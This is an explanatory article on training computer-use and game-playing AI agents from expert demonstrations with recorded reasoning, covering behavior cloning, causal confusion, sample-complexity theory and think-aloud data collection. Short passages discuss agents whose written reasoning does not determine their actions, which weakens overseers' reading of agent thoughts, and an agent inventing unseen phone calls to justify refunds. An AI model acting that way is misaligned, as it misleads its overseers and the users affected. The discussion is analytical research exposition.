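# Expert demonstrations with recorded reasoning as training data for AI agents: what they add to action logs

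## What an expert trace contains, and how an agent is trained on it

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by operating software. It reads what is on a screen, clicks or types, and uses the result to choose its next action. One way to build such an agent is imitation learning, in which developers record experts doing a job and train a model to do what the experts did. An *action log* records only what the expert saw and did at each step. An *expert trace* adds the expert's reasoning to some or all of the steps. The expert is usually a person who knows the work, but in some experiments it is another AI system.

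For example, a bookkeeper is asked to enter the March invoice from a supplier, Harlow Paper, into the accounts. The action log might look like this:

| Step | On the screen | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inbox with two messages from Harlow Paper, March 17 at the top and March 3 below it | Click the March 17 message |
| 2 | Invoice 1192 for $412, with the note "replaces 1180" | Switch to the accounts program |
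| 3 | Harlow Paper's account, with invoice 1180 for $421 unpaid | Click "Void" beside 1180 |
| 4 | An empty invoice form | Type the number 1192 and the amount 412 |
| 5 | The completed form | Click "Save" |

The expert trace has the same observations and actions, and at three of the steps the bookkeeper has given a reason.

| Step | Action | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click the March 17 message | "Two invoices for one month. The later one is probably a correction, so I'll start there." |
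| 2 | Switch to the accounts program | (none) |
| 3 | Click "Void" beside 1180 | "1192 replaces this one. If both stay open we'll pay twice." |
| 4 | Type the number and the amount | (none) |
| 5 | Click "Save" | "412, not 421. That matches the new invoice." |

What is on the screen at each step is the *observation*, what the bookkeeper does about it is the *action*, and the whole series in order is the *trajectory*. Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, their report on a model that operates computers from screenshots, write an action log as

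(instruction, (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (oₙ, aₙ))

where o is an observation and a an action. They then place a thought before each action. With r for the reasoning, an expert trace is

(instruction, (o₁, r₁, a₁), (o₂, r₂, a₂), …, (oₙ, rₙ, aₙ))

A *policy* is the rule, here a trained model, that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. It is usually written π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of action aₜ given the history hₜ, which is the instruction and everything that has happened up to the current screen. In practice, developers trim the history because screenshots take up much of a model's input. Qin and colleagues keep the last five screenshots.

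Raw recordings are much messier than the tables above. A single task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard events. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an open project for training computer-use agents, merges these events into a dozen kinds of action, such as click, write and hotkey. It also pairs each click with a frame from before the mouse began to move, because a screenshot with the cursor already on the correct button would reveal where to click. After this cleaning, its 22,625 human demonstrations average 18.6 steps.

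If the bookkeeper worked in a live accounts system, a mistake would cost money and nobody could rerun the task. A *training environment* is a software setting that developers can reset, with tasks, tools and a check of the result. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a task in such a setting as an instruction, an environment and a verifier, which is a program that determines whether the agent achieved the objective. For the invoice, the verifier would check that 1192 is in the books at $412 and that 1180 is void. Scale AI, a company that supplies such environments, similarly says that its verifiers check for measurable changes in the system rather than plausible text. This kind of check covers only the outcome, so a bookkeeper who made the right entries for bad reasons would pass.

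### Imitating the actions

*Behavior cloning* is the plainest form of imitation: the developer trains the policy to predict the expert's action from the expert's situation. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action, summed over the steps:

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Step 1 adds about 0.22 to the loss if the policy gives the bookkeeper's click a probability of 0.8, and about 3 if it gives the click a probability of 0.05. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that this loss is very common in practice and also underlies language modeling, where the "action" is the next piece of text. A language model can therefore learn to operate a computer with this same loss, once developers write the clicks and keystrokes out as text.

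The method's familiar weakness is that a log covers only the situations the expert got into. An agent that opens the March 3 message by mistake reaches a screen the log has no example of, and one error may lead to the next. In older theory, the number of demonstrations needed could grow with the square of the task's length when every step can earn or lose reward. Foster and colleagues proved that with the logarithmic loss the growth is only linear if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the policy shares its parameters across steps, and some policy the model can represent matches the expert exactly. The last condition is hard to meet with an action log, because the model has to find in the history whatever determined the expert's choice.

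### Adding the reasoning

With an expert trace, the model must first write the reasoning and then produce the action. The probability of the two together splits into a product, so its logarithm splits into a sum:

log p(rₜ, aₜ | hₜ) = log p(rₜ | hₜ) + log p(aₜ | hₜ, rₜ)

and the loss over the whole trace becomes

L = −Σₜ [log p(rₜ | hₜ) + log p(aₜ | hₜ, rₜ)]

The history now includes the reasoning from earlier steps. At step 3, the reasoning term trains the model to produce the remark about paying twice when the screen shows invoice 1180 as unpaid, and the action term trains it to click "Void" given both the screen and the remark. At steps where the bookkeeper gave no reason, there is no reasoning term, and only the ordinary cloning loss remains.

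The two terms are rarely the same size. A language model predicts text in small fragments called tokens, each with its own logarithm, and a sentence of reasoning has many more tokens than a click. Unless developers reweight the terms, much of the training goes into the wording of the reasons. *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) puts an explicit weight on the reasoning term, set at 2 for its experiments in a simulated grid of rooms. The formula also does not require the action to depend on the reasoning. The model predicts the action from both the history and the reasoning, so if it can predict the click from the screen alone, it may ignore the reasoning.

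In use, an agent has no expert to supply reasons, so it writes its own, adds them to the history and chooses an action based on the result. Wang and colleagues run their agents this way, with a thought and then an action at each step. Training differs from use because the action follows the reasoning in the dataset during training, but follows the agent's own reasoning, including any errors, during use. An agent that mistakenly writes "the earlier invoice is the original, so I'll enter that one" is likely to enter the wrong invoice. Hu and Clune reduce this difference gradually. At the start of training, the part of their model that chooses actions receives only thoughts from the dataset. Thoughts generated by the model steadily replace these, until that part receives only generated thoughts by the end of training.

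The reason-then-act format goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* added language to the set of actions open to a model. A thought is an action that leaves the environment unchanged and only adds to the context for later steps. The main experiments involved no training. They prompted Google's PaLM-540B with a few worked examples in which people had typed their thoughts alongside their actions, so the prompt amounted to a handful of very short expert traces. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, the model answered 27.4% correctly with thoughts and 25.7% with actions alone. On the fact-checking set FEVER, the figures were 60.9% and 58.9%.

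Those are narrow margins, and a later paper disputed the explanation for ReAct's results. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance in tasks such as the text game AlfWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, not to the interleaving of thoughts with actions. Even using synonyms in the examples could hurt performance. These findings are about prompting, and training may work differently. When Yao and colleagues prompted two smaller models on HotpotQA, the reason-then-act format came last of four. After they fine-tuned the same models on 3,000 trajectories, it came first. A model had generated those trajectories, and the researchers had kept only the ones with correct answers, so the result is evidence about the format but doesn't show what human reasoning would add.

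### Where the reasoning comes from, and what to ask of it

An expert may speak or type the reasoning while working, as the players did for ByteDance's game-playing agent in *Game-TARS* (2025), or recall it afterwards, for instance while watching a replay. Often there is only an action log, and developers have a language model write reasons to fit the actions, as Qin and colleagues and the OpenCUA team did with human demonstrations. (Some methods instead treat the missing reasoning as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity to infer during training.) The bookkeeper's written remark about paying twice would look the same in all of these cases.

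Three questions apply to the reasoning in a trace, wherever it came from: does it accurately describe how the expert decided, does it help the agent learn, and does the trained agent act on the reasoning it writes? The answer can be yes to one and no to another, even in a trace of five steps.

Suppose the bookkeeper opened the March 17 message because it was at the top of the list, and thought of the correction only when someone asked. The recorded reason is then false, but it may still be good training data, because an agent that has learned to look for corrections can find the right invoice even when the inbox lists the oldest message first. If the bookkeeper had accurately said "I always open the top one", an agent that learned this habit would open the superseded invoice once the sorting changed. *Report accuracy* is the degree to which stated reasons match what determined the decision,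 and a rise in the agent's success rate doesn't measure it.

Qin and colleagues warn that when a model is given an action and reconstructs the reasoning behind it, it may write a thought that superficially matches the action but has no causal connection to it.

Suppose the remark at step 3 is true and training on it improved the agent. The agent reaches a similar screen, writes that the new invoice replaces the old one, and clicks "Void". To learn whether the sentence affected the click, a tester could replace it with "1180 is a separate order, so it stays open" and let the agent continue. If the agent still clicks "Void", the screen probably determined the action and the sentence had no effect. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an agent's written reasoning determines its next action. Safety arguments depend heavily on it. Hu and Clune, for example, propose that an overseer could read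 an agent's thoughts and step in before it does something dangerous, which works only if the dangerous action depends on a thought the overseer can see.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually start with an existing model that can already read text and often images. They then use *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model further to reproduce given examples. Fine-tuning on an action log is behavior cloning, while fine-tuning on an expert trace minimizes the loss with both terms. Developers can also leave chosen steps out of the loss. Qin and colleagues had annotators mark mistaken actions and supply the right ones, then trained the model only on the corrections. Each mistake stayed in the history the model saw before the correction, so the model could learn to recover from an error without learning to make it.

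*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding the results of its own attempts. In a common version, the agent tries the same task several times, Yu and colleagues using eight attempts, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward R, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training procedure then compares each attempt with its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

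Training makes the text and actions of an attempt more likely if its score, A, is positive and less likely if A is negative. With two successes in eight attempts, A is about 1.7 for each success and about −0.6 for each failure. The reward applies to everything the agent wrote during the attempt, so a false or pointless sentence before the right click also becomes more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

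Demonstrations usually come before reinforcement learning, mainly because they bring the agent to a level at which some of its attempts succeed. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model in three rounds, the last on about 115,000 tasks with trajectories drawn from tutorial videos and from models' own runs. When the gains from fine-tuning leveled off, they switched to reinforcement learning on about 12,000 tasks. This stage added roughly 15 points on each of the two hardest of their four benchmarks.

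Demonstrations can also make a poor starting point. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained computer-use agent that solved 22.87% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop work. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 23.60%. When the agent was first fine-tuned on a little over a hundred successful trajectories from a different AI system, and then trained with reinforcement learning, it scored 14.74%. The other system divided its work among several components and used actions that the agent did not have, and even after conversion its trajectories were unlike anything the agent tended to produce. Fine-tuning on them also narrowed the agent's choices so much that it struggled to explore afterwards. A better method reduced each demonstration to a short plan, let the agent carry out the plan in its own way, and used a stored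 success during reinforcement learning only when all of the agent's unaided attempts at a task had failed. This raised the score to 32.13%.

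## What a log of actions leaves undetermined

Suppose an online shop trains an agent on its log of past refunds, and every refund in the log went to a new customer for an order under $50. The support staff may have been following the rule "refund small orders" or the rule "refund new customers". Both rules fit every row, and would still fit after a thousand more rows like these. The rules lead to different decisions only when a returning customer asks for a refund on a $30 order or a new customer asks for one on a $200 order. What the agent does then depends on which rule it happened to learn.

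*CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from camera images, gives a physical example of the same problem. A person shows a robot how to make coffee, and the cup always stands next to a bowl. Only the cup matters to the person, but the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works in every training example.

One more demonstration, such as a $30 refund to a returning customer, would rule out the new-customer rule. But cases that distinguish between the rules may be rare in ordinary work, and a log of refunds may have no row for a request that the staff turned down. A recorded reason, such as "it's under fifty, so I just approve it", can distinguish between them even when a request fits both rules.

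### Causal confusion

Causal confusion is a failure in which a cloned policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action rather than on its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two identical neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's input includes the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other network's input has the dashboard masked out. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings very well, but it drives badly on the road because the light comes on only after someone has braked. The second network drives well even though it has less information.

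Developers usually check a trained model by measuring how well it predicts demonstrations held back from training. This check misses the error because the light comes on with the brake in those recordings too. The light stops being a reliable guide to braking only when the policy drives, because its own actions then determine what it sees. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared policies with and without access to the car's past positions. The policy with the history predicted held-back demonstrations better, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy.

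In experiments on simple control tasks and Atari games, adding the expert's previous action to a policy's input made it learn less well from demonstrations. Policies trained without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies given it needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score or never reached it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this the copycat problem, in which the policy learns to repeat whatever the expert did last.

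ByteDance's game-playing agent met the copycat problem at a much larger scale. Its logs divide play into steps of a fraction of a second, and players hold keys down, so over 90% of the actions repeat the previous one. The plain cloning loss adds up all the steps equally and therefore mostly trains the model to continue. The *Game-TARS* team gave each action the weight

ω = (1/2)^(k−1)

where k is the number of steps in a row on which the action has been the same. A new action has weight 1, its first repeat 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, so a key held for fifty steps counts for just under two steps in total.

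| Training loss | Accuracy, all steps | Accuracy, non-repeated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 59% | 12% |
| Repeats down-weighted | 47% | 39% |

The plain loss gave the better model by the usual measure. The 12% and 39% in the last column are not directly comparable, because the team defined non-repeated steps as those where the model *predicted* a change of action, so each model had its own set of steps. Success rates in actual play are firmer evidence. Down-weighting raised them from 14.5% to 22.2% on combat tasks and from 37.8% to 42.3% on tasks in menus and other interfaces, but only from 44.9% to 46.2% on exploration and object handling.

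Down-weighting focuses training on the moments when the player changed course. It adds no information about why the player changed course, so a model can still associate the change with the wrong feature of the screen.

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that looks for the features that cause the expert's actions. If the input has n features, each of which may or may not influence the expert, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train one network that can act on any of these sets. To find the right set, they either ask the expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagree most, or run the policies and compare their rewards. The reward method is easy to apply in a training environment, which can generate a $30 refund request from a returning customer. But someone has to know the correct refund rule to write the check that determines the reward.

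Recording an expert's reasons takes less effort than asking the expert about new situations, but it gives weaker evidence, because the answer to a new request is a decision and a reason is only the expert's account of one. Some remarks don't help at all. "I'll refund this one" predicts the refund perfectly, but the agent must then learn when to write the remark, and two rules that explain the refund equally well also explain the remark equally well. Researchers have also tried other records of what mattered to the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to reduce causal confusion.

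Researchers disagree about whether the problem is one of causes or of covariate shift, the difference between the situations in the demonstrations and those the policy gets itself into. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, conclude that under either name it remains "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". In their system, a robot's main model stays fixed while a small module learns corrections from a human operator who takes over at difficult moments. The correction is the operator's action minus the main model's output. If the module receives that output as an input, it can cancel it, and then has to learn the operator's entire action from a handful of takeovers. Guo and colleagues proved that this shortcut is an exact solution to the training problem, so more data will not remove it. They withheld that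 input, and two hours of human data raised success at inserting a plug from 10.0% to 53.3%.

### Knowledge that the expert had and the log lacks

The cause of the driver's braking was visible through the windshield, but some causes are missing from the recording altogether. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), a driver also reacts to car horns, and the recordings have no sound. Similarly, a support worker may have approved a refund because the customer phoned to say that a mug arrived broken. If the log does not include calls, the reason cannot be found by analyzing it.

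Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, work through a small example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, so every row ends with a prize. A model trained on it correctly learns that when the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1:

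P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = 1

An agent that imitates the expert without knowing where the prize is can only pick a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain of finding the prize in whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The correct calculation treats the agent's choice as an intervention, written do(·), which has no bearing on where the prize already was:

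P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = P(prize in 1) = 1/2

The problem goes away if the agent can see what the expert knew, or if its observations are rich enough to reveal it.

In longer tasks the agent can keep acting on the false belief. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) simulated an expert who knows which of five levers is correct and a learner who sees only the expert's pulls and an unreliable signal after each one. Say the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the signal is wrong 40% of the time. A learner that mistakes its own random first pull for the expert's treats it as 36-to-1 evidence that the lever is correct (0.9/0.025). A negative signal is only 1.5-to-1 evidence against the lever (0.6/0.4), so the learner pulls it again, and each pull strengthens the false belief.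 In the settings where cloning failed, the simulated learner was still right only one time in five after 2,000 steps.

Learners that trained on their own attempts matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information, because they did not count their own pulls as evidence. Swamy and colleagues proved a more general result for tasks in which the hidden fact stays the same, the history eventually reveals it, and early mistakes are recoverable. A single refund decision does not meet the last condition, because there is no later attempt in which to correct a mistake.

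An expert's recorded reason can supply a fact missing from the action log, such as "she called, the mug was broken" as the reason for a refund. But if the agent has no access to calls, training it to predict the recorded reasoning teaches it to write that sentence when nothing on its screen shows that a call took place. When deployed, it may then invent calls and approve refunds because of them. The recorded reason is more useful to the developers, because it shows them that the agent needs the call records or a way to ask the customer.

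### Options that leave no action behind

A support worker who refunded an order for a mug may have wanted to send a replacement but found that it was out of stock. The log records the refund but not this preference, so an agent trained on it will probably offer refunds even when mugs are in stock. The cloning loss contains only the probability of the action taken, so it doesn't distinguish between a replacement the worker seriously considered and an option the worker never thought of.

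*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) opens by comparing learning mathematics from a master's polished proofs with learning it while also watching the false starts and abandoned approaches. An action log contains some false starts, such as a page the worker opened and then closed, but it omits those the worker dismissed without acting on them. A worker's recorded remark, such as "I'd replace it, but we're out", includes both the rejected option and the condition under which it would have been right.

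### How much a few stated reasons are worth

Return to the two refund rules and suppose that each is equally likely at the start. Three workers each explain one refund, and all three say that the order was small. Let q be the probability that a stated reason names the true rule, and assume that the workers' errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the small-order rule is the true one becomes

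q³ / (q³ + (1 − q)³)

| q | Confidence after three matching reasons |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 23% |

If each stated reason is correct with probability q = 0.9, three sentences of recorded reasoning nearly settle a question that the action log could not settle at any length. At q = 0.5, the reasons provide no information. Below 0.5, they favor the wrong answer, which could happen if staff quote the official policy while following a habit.

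The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the workers' errors are independent. Workers at one shop share the same training and manual, so if one gives a wrong reason, the others may well give it too. If all three repeat the manual, and the manual is right with probability 0.9, their agreement is no better evidence than one worker's reason, and confidence stays at 90%.

Partial sharing also weakens the evidence considerably. Suppose there is a 20% chance that everyone is repeating the manual and an 80% chance that they answer independently, with q = 0.9 either way. If the small-order rule is true, all three name it with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.763. If it is false, they do so with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.021. Confidence is then about 97.3%, and the chance of being wrong is roughly 19 times what it was under independence. Asking more people at the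 same shop doesn't fix this. A hundred identical answers would leave confidence at about 90%, because with that much agreement the manual is almost certainly the source. Answers from workers trained elsewhere, or a single request on which the rules lead to different actions, would be more informative.

### How many examples the theory requires

Learning theory has a general version of the question: how many more examples does a learner need if it sees only the answers and not the steps that led to them? Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, model an expert as a fixed rule f that reads a string of symbols and adds one more. Starting from a prompt, the expert applies f a total of T times, and the last symbol is the answer. The learner knows that f belongs to some family F. For symbols that are 0 or 1, the number of examples m that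 is enough to learn to give the right answers is

steps hidden: m = O((T · d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε)

steps visible: m = O((d · log T · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε)

Here ε is the share of new prompts on which the learner may be wrong, and δ is the probability that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee fail. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the family F is. It is the largest number of inputs for which F contains a rule matching every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. O(·) leaves out constant factors.

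When the steps are hidden, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the length of the reasoning. Joshi and colleagues proved that this is sometimes unavoidable by constructing families for which a learner given fewer than dT/2 examples is wrong on at least a quarter of prompts, with probability at least 0.8. But if F contains a finite number of rules, |F|, then 2(log|F| + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough whether or not the steps are visible. Hanneke and colleagues later showed that the number of examples needed with hidden steps can grow with the length of the reasoning at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the family.

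For visible steps, the dependence on length has since disappeared. Hanneke and colleagues removed the log T factor at the price of a larger constant, and Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, then reached the best possible rate, which for 0-or-1 symbols is

m = O((d + log(1/δ)) / ε)

Learning to reproduce a whole trace therefore takes no more examples, up to a constant, than learning a single step. Li's learning procedure is far too slow to run, but *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) matches its rate for 0-or-1 symbols by taking a majority vote among models trained on random resamples of the data.

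An action log falls between the hidden and visible cases because it records the clicks but not the thinking between them. The relevant T is then closer to the number of unrecorded steps of thought behind each action. A routine click may involve almost no such steps, so the theory gives little reason to record the reasoning behind it.

These bounds depend on how long the reasoning is and take no account of what is in it. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how well the visible steps separate the true rule from its rivals. For two rules h₁ and h₂ they define

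I(h₁, h₂) = −log P(h₁ and h₂ give the same steps and the same answer)

where P is the probability over a randomly drawn prompt. The CoT information I(ε) is the smallest value of this quantity between the true rule and any rule in the family H that gives wrong answers on more than a share ε of prompts. For a finite family, the number of examples that is enough is

m = (log|H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

With answers alone, ε replaces I(ε). Because I(ε) is never smaller than ε, visible steps cannot hurt under these assumptions. If the steps are unrelated to the answers, they don't help. If every trace reveals the whole rule, I(ε) is infinite and one example is enough.

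In the refund example, suppose 1 request in 100 separates the two rules, and the shop wants 95% certainty of finding the right one. Then |H| = 2, δ = 0.05 and log(2/0.05) ≈ 3.7, so the formula gives about 370 requests if the shop has only the decisions. If the staff also state the true rule on a random half of the requests, the rules look the same on only 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of them. I(ε) is then about 0.7, and six requests are enough.

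That calculation assumes that every stated reason is true, and human reasoning breaks this assumption and most of the theory's others. In the models above, the visible steps are the computation that produced the answer, complete and in order. People leave steps out and sometimes supply reasons afterwards. Altabaa and colleagues also consider traces with errors, which they note are common when people write them by hand, and the minimum number of examples in their bound rises with the noise. The theory further assumes that some rule in the family reproduces the expert's steps exactly. When a family can match the answers but none of the steps, fitting the traces may not help at all, and the learner would do better to ignore them. An expert's remarks about phone calls that the agent cannot hear create a mild form of this mismatch.

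Another assumption is that training prompts and later prompts come from the same source. The original refund log violates this assumption because training never includes the requests for which the rules give different results, so none of these bounds covers what the agent will do with those requests.

People also don't reason the same way each time. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) models an expert who draws each step from a probability distribution, so a full trace reveals only one sample from each distribution. Learning from traces is then no longer equivalent, in general, to learning a single step, and can take vastly more examples to reach the same accuracy. Seeing the steps still helps in the specific model the paper studies, where each step depends on the last d symbols. With d² steps, the learner needs on the order of d/ε traces if it sees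 the steps and d²/ε examples if it doesn't, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Finally, the theory assumes a single expert, while real datasets pool many. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) studied experts who always agree on the answer but reach it by different steps. They proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that mixing traces from just two such experts can make learning computationally infeasible, even when traces from either one alone would be easy to learn from. This can happen even when every trace is labeled with its author, if the way questions are divided among the experts is itself hard to learn. Labels are still useful because they let a developer train one model per expert and have each propose an answer. With enough traces from each expert, at least one proposal will usually be right, and in a training environment the verifier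 could then pick it out.

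## Recording experts' reasoning while they work

Experts have to explain their reasoning while they are busy with the job. They can talk while working, answer occasional questions, or write everything out. The method affects how many reasons the developer gets and how much of the final wording is the expert's own.

### The parts of a recording setup

To record the bookkeeper entering the Harlow Paper invoice, a developer first needs a task and a start state. Here, these are the instruction and a copy of the accounts in which invoice 1180 is still unpaid. If every recording begins from the same state, several bookkeepers can do the same task and an agent can attempt it later. ByteDance built a system like this for the computer-use agent in its *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), using several thousand virtual machines, which are software copies of Windows, Ubuntu or Android devices. Each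 session has an identifier that links the task to its machine, and the same machines are used for human recordings, benchmark tests and reinforcement learning.

The recorder then has to capture what the bookkeeper sees and does, so it saves screen images, mouse and keyboard events, and tool calls, which are commands sent straight to a program instead of through its buttons. On ByteDance's machines, an agent can download a file in the browser and process it from a terminal in the same session. The exact text of the terminal command records the processing step better than a screenshot does.

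The expert's reasoning has to be recorded separately from the actions, usually through a microphone or a text box. Speaking leaves the expert's hands free, but a person or software must transcribe the recording. Typing needs no transcription but interrupts the work.

All of these streams need a common clock, because people do not finish a sentence and then click. Part of the bookkeeper's recording might look like this:

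| Time (seconds) | Channel | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 41.0 | Screen | Harlow Paper's account opens, with 1180 unpaid |
| 42.5 | Speech | "1192 replaces this one…" |
| 44.1 | Mouse | Click "Void" beside 1180 |
| 44.6 | Screen | 1180 changes to void |
| 45.2 | Speech | "…if both stay open we'll pay twice." |
| 48.0 | Speech | "Good, that's gone." |

An expert trace places reasoning before the action, so the developer has to decide which of the bookkeeper's remarks belong before the click. The first clearly does. The second came after the click, although the bookkeeper may have had the thought earlier. The third describes the result, so placing it before the click would train the model to generate reports of success before the action has happened.

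The last step is to check the result, either with a verifier or by having a second person review the recording. Checking is easiest in a training environment. A recording of ordinary work on the expert's own computer is more realistic, but often no program can determine whether the work was right.

### Players who talk as they play

*Game-TARS*, from ByteDance, collected think-aloud recordings on a very large scale. Its recording program captured the screen, the keyboard and mouse, and the player's voice in parallel. Players were told to voice their thoughts at three or more key moments per minute, rather than at every step, because steps last only 50 to 100 milliseconds and a player's thinking changes much more slowly. At the minimum rate, that is one remark for every 200 to 400 steps. Every trajectory must also have reasoning at its first step, as a plan, and at its last, as a summary.

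Speech-recognition software transcribed the audio, and a language model then edited the transcript to remove noise and make it more logically consistent. For example, a player who says "left, no, hang on, there's loads of them, right" has changed plan mid-sentence. A cleaned version might read "There are many enemies on the left, so I will go right." The cleaned version is probably easier to learn from, but it is a less accurate record of how the player decided.

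The team also had to correct the timing of the actions. Small delays in the recorder made the keyboard and mouse signals lag behind the screen images, so the image paired with an action could already show the action's effect. A model trained on such pairs learns to infer the player's action from its effect on the screen. This is useless in live play, because the agent has to act before anything changes. (OpenCUA avoided a similar leak by choosing a frame from before the mouse began to move.) To measure the delay, the team used a vision model to find the cursor in each frame and compared its path with the recorded mouse movements. If the cursor moves right two frames before the log records that movement, the log is two frames late.

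Finally, the team used software to move each thought to the later action that best matched it in meaning. This suits players who announce a plan some seconds before carrying it out. It works less well for players who explain a move just after making it, because the explanation may be attached to the next similar move instead.

The resulting think-aloud data made up more than half of the game play in the training mix:

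| Game data | Tokens | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 61 billion | 50 |
| Actions with reasoning written later by a model | 45 billion | 50 |
| Actions with think-aloud reasoning | 127 billion | 500 |

These counts cover whole trajectories, including the screen images, so the players' words are probably a small part of the 127 billion. The full set of game recordings totals more than 20,000 hours. If think-aloud recordings make up the same share of the hours as of the tokens, players talked through about 11,000 hours of play, or roughly two million remarks at three a minute.

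The three kinds of data came from different recordings, and the team chose games that call for reasoning for the think-aloud part, so the mix can't show which kind helped the agent most. In an early version of the training, the team used the action logs first, then the model-written reasoning, then the think-aloud traces. This made the final agent worse, so the team switched to blending all three in a single stage.

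### When talking stops the action

Some players stopped playing while they talked, so the recordings paired a large amount of reasoning with the action "do nothing". For example, a player might stand still in a corridor and explain that the door ahead needs a key, which is probably upstairs. The remark may be accurate and useful, but a model trained on this pair learns to wait after reasoning about a key.

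The team also found that the think-aloud reasoning and the model-written reasoning were both too abstract to guide the next action precisely. A thought like "I need to find better equipment" describes what a player wants, but it is consistent with almost any key press.

The team dealt with this after the main training, using *rejection sampling*, in which a model generates many candidates and developers keep only those that pass a test. The procedure first looked for steps where a thought might matter. The trained agent predicted each of the player's actions from the history alone, without writing any reasoning. Where it predicted correctly, the team left the step as it was. Where it failed, the agent wrote a candidate thought and predicted the action again on the basis of that thought. The thought stayed in the data only if the new prediction matched what the player had done:

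keep r if the action predicted from (o, r) = the player's action

where o is the observation and r the candidate thought. When the player repeated one action many times, the team merged the repeated thoughts and kept only the first. A language model then made the remaining thoughts shorter and clearer, and the team adjusted how many steps had one.

The filter removes remarks that don't lead to an action, and it should break the link between reasoning and standing still wherever the player was doing something. But after filtering, only the actions are still the player's, because the remaining thoughts are the agent's. The team had chosen live recording because it thought a player's thinking was nearly impossible to reconstruct afterwards. Yet at the steps the filter worked on, it ended up with reasoning that a model had written to lead to a known action.

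A match can also happen by luck. Suppose an irrelevant thought is followed by the right action one time in ten, and the agent tries eight such thoughts at a step. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. The risk is highest at steps where the player acted on a whim or made a mistake, because there may be no good reason to find. Passing the filter is evidence that a thought helps the agent predict the action, but not that the player was thinking the same thing.

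### Thinking never, always or sometimes

The team also compared running the agent with no thoughts, with a thought at every step, and with thoughts only when it chose to write one.

| Thinking | Minecraft (success) | Doom (reward) | Race (seconds to first checkpoint) | 2048 (score) | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 13.2 | 12.4 | 445 | 22 |
| Every step | 45% | 7.2 | 11.3 | 986 | 68 |
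| Sparse | 63% | 11.5 | 9.3 | 924 | 37 |

With thinking, the agent more than doubled its score in 2048, a sliding-number puzzle in which every move needs planning. In the shooting game Doom, it did best without thinking, and thinking at every step cut its reward by nearly half. The team attributes this partly to delay and partly to false reasoning, in which the agent wrote that it had already reached a goal and stopped trying. Thinking at only some steps worked best in Minecraft and in the race, and came close to the top score in 2048 with about half as many tokens.

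Recording a reason at every step may give an agent more than it can use, at least in fast tasks. The comparison does not show whether live recording is worthwhile, because all three rows concern how the agent thinks during play, and none compares an agent trained on players' speech with one trained on model-written reasoning.

### Experts and novices at their own computers

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes a pilot study that tried to add reasoning to actions already recorded. The report calls this method ineffective because recovering the annotator's original thoughts was nearly impossible, but it gives no figures from the pilot. For the think-aloud method that followed, annotators talked while they worked, and a recording tool ran in the background on their own computers.

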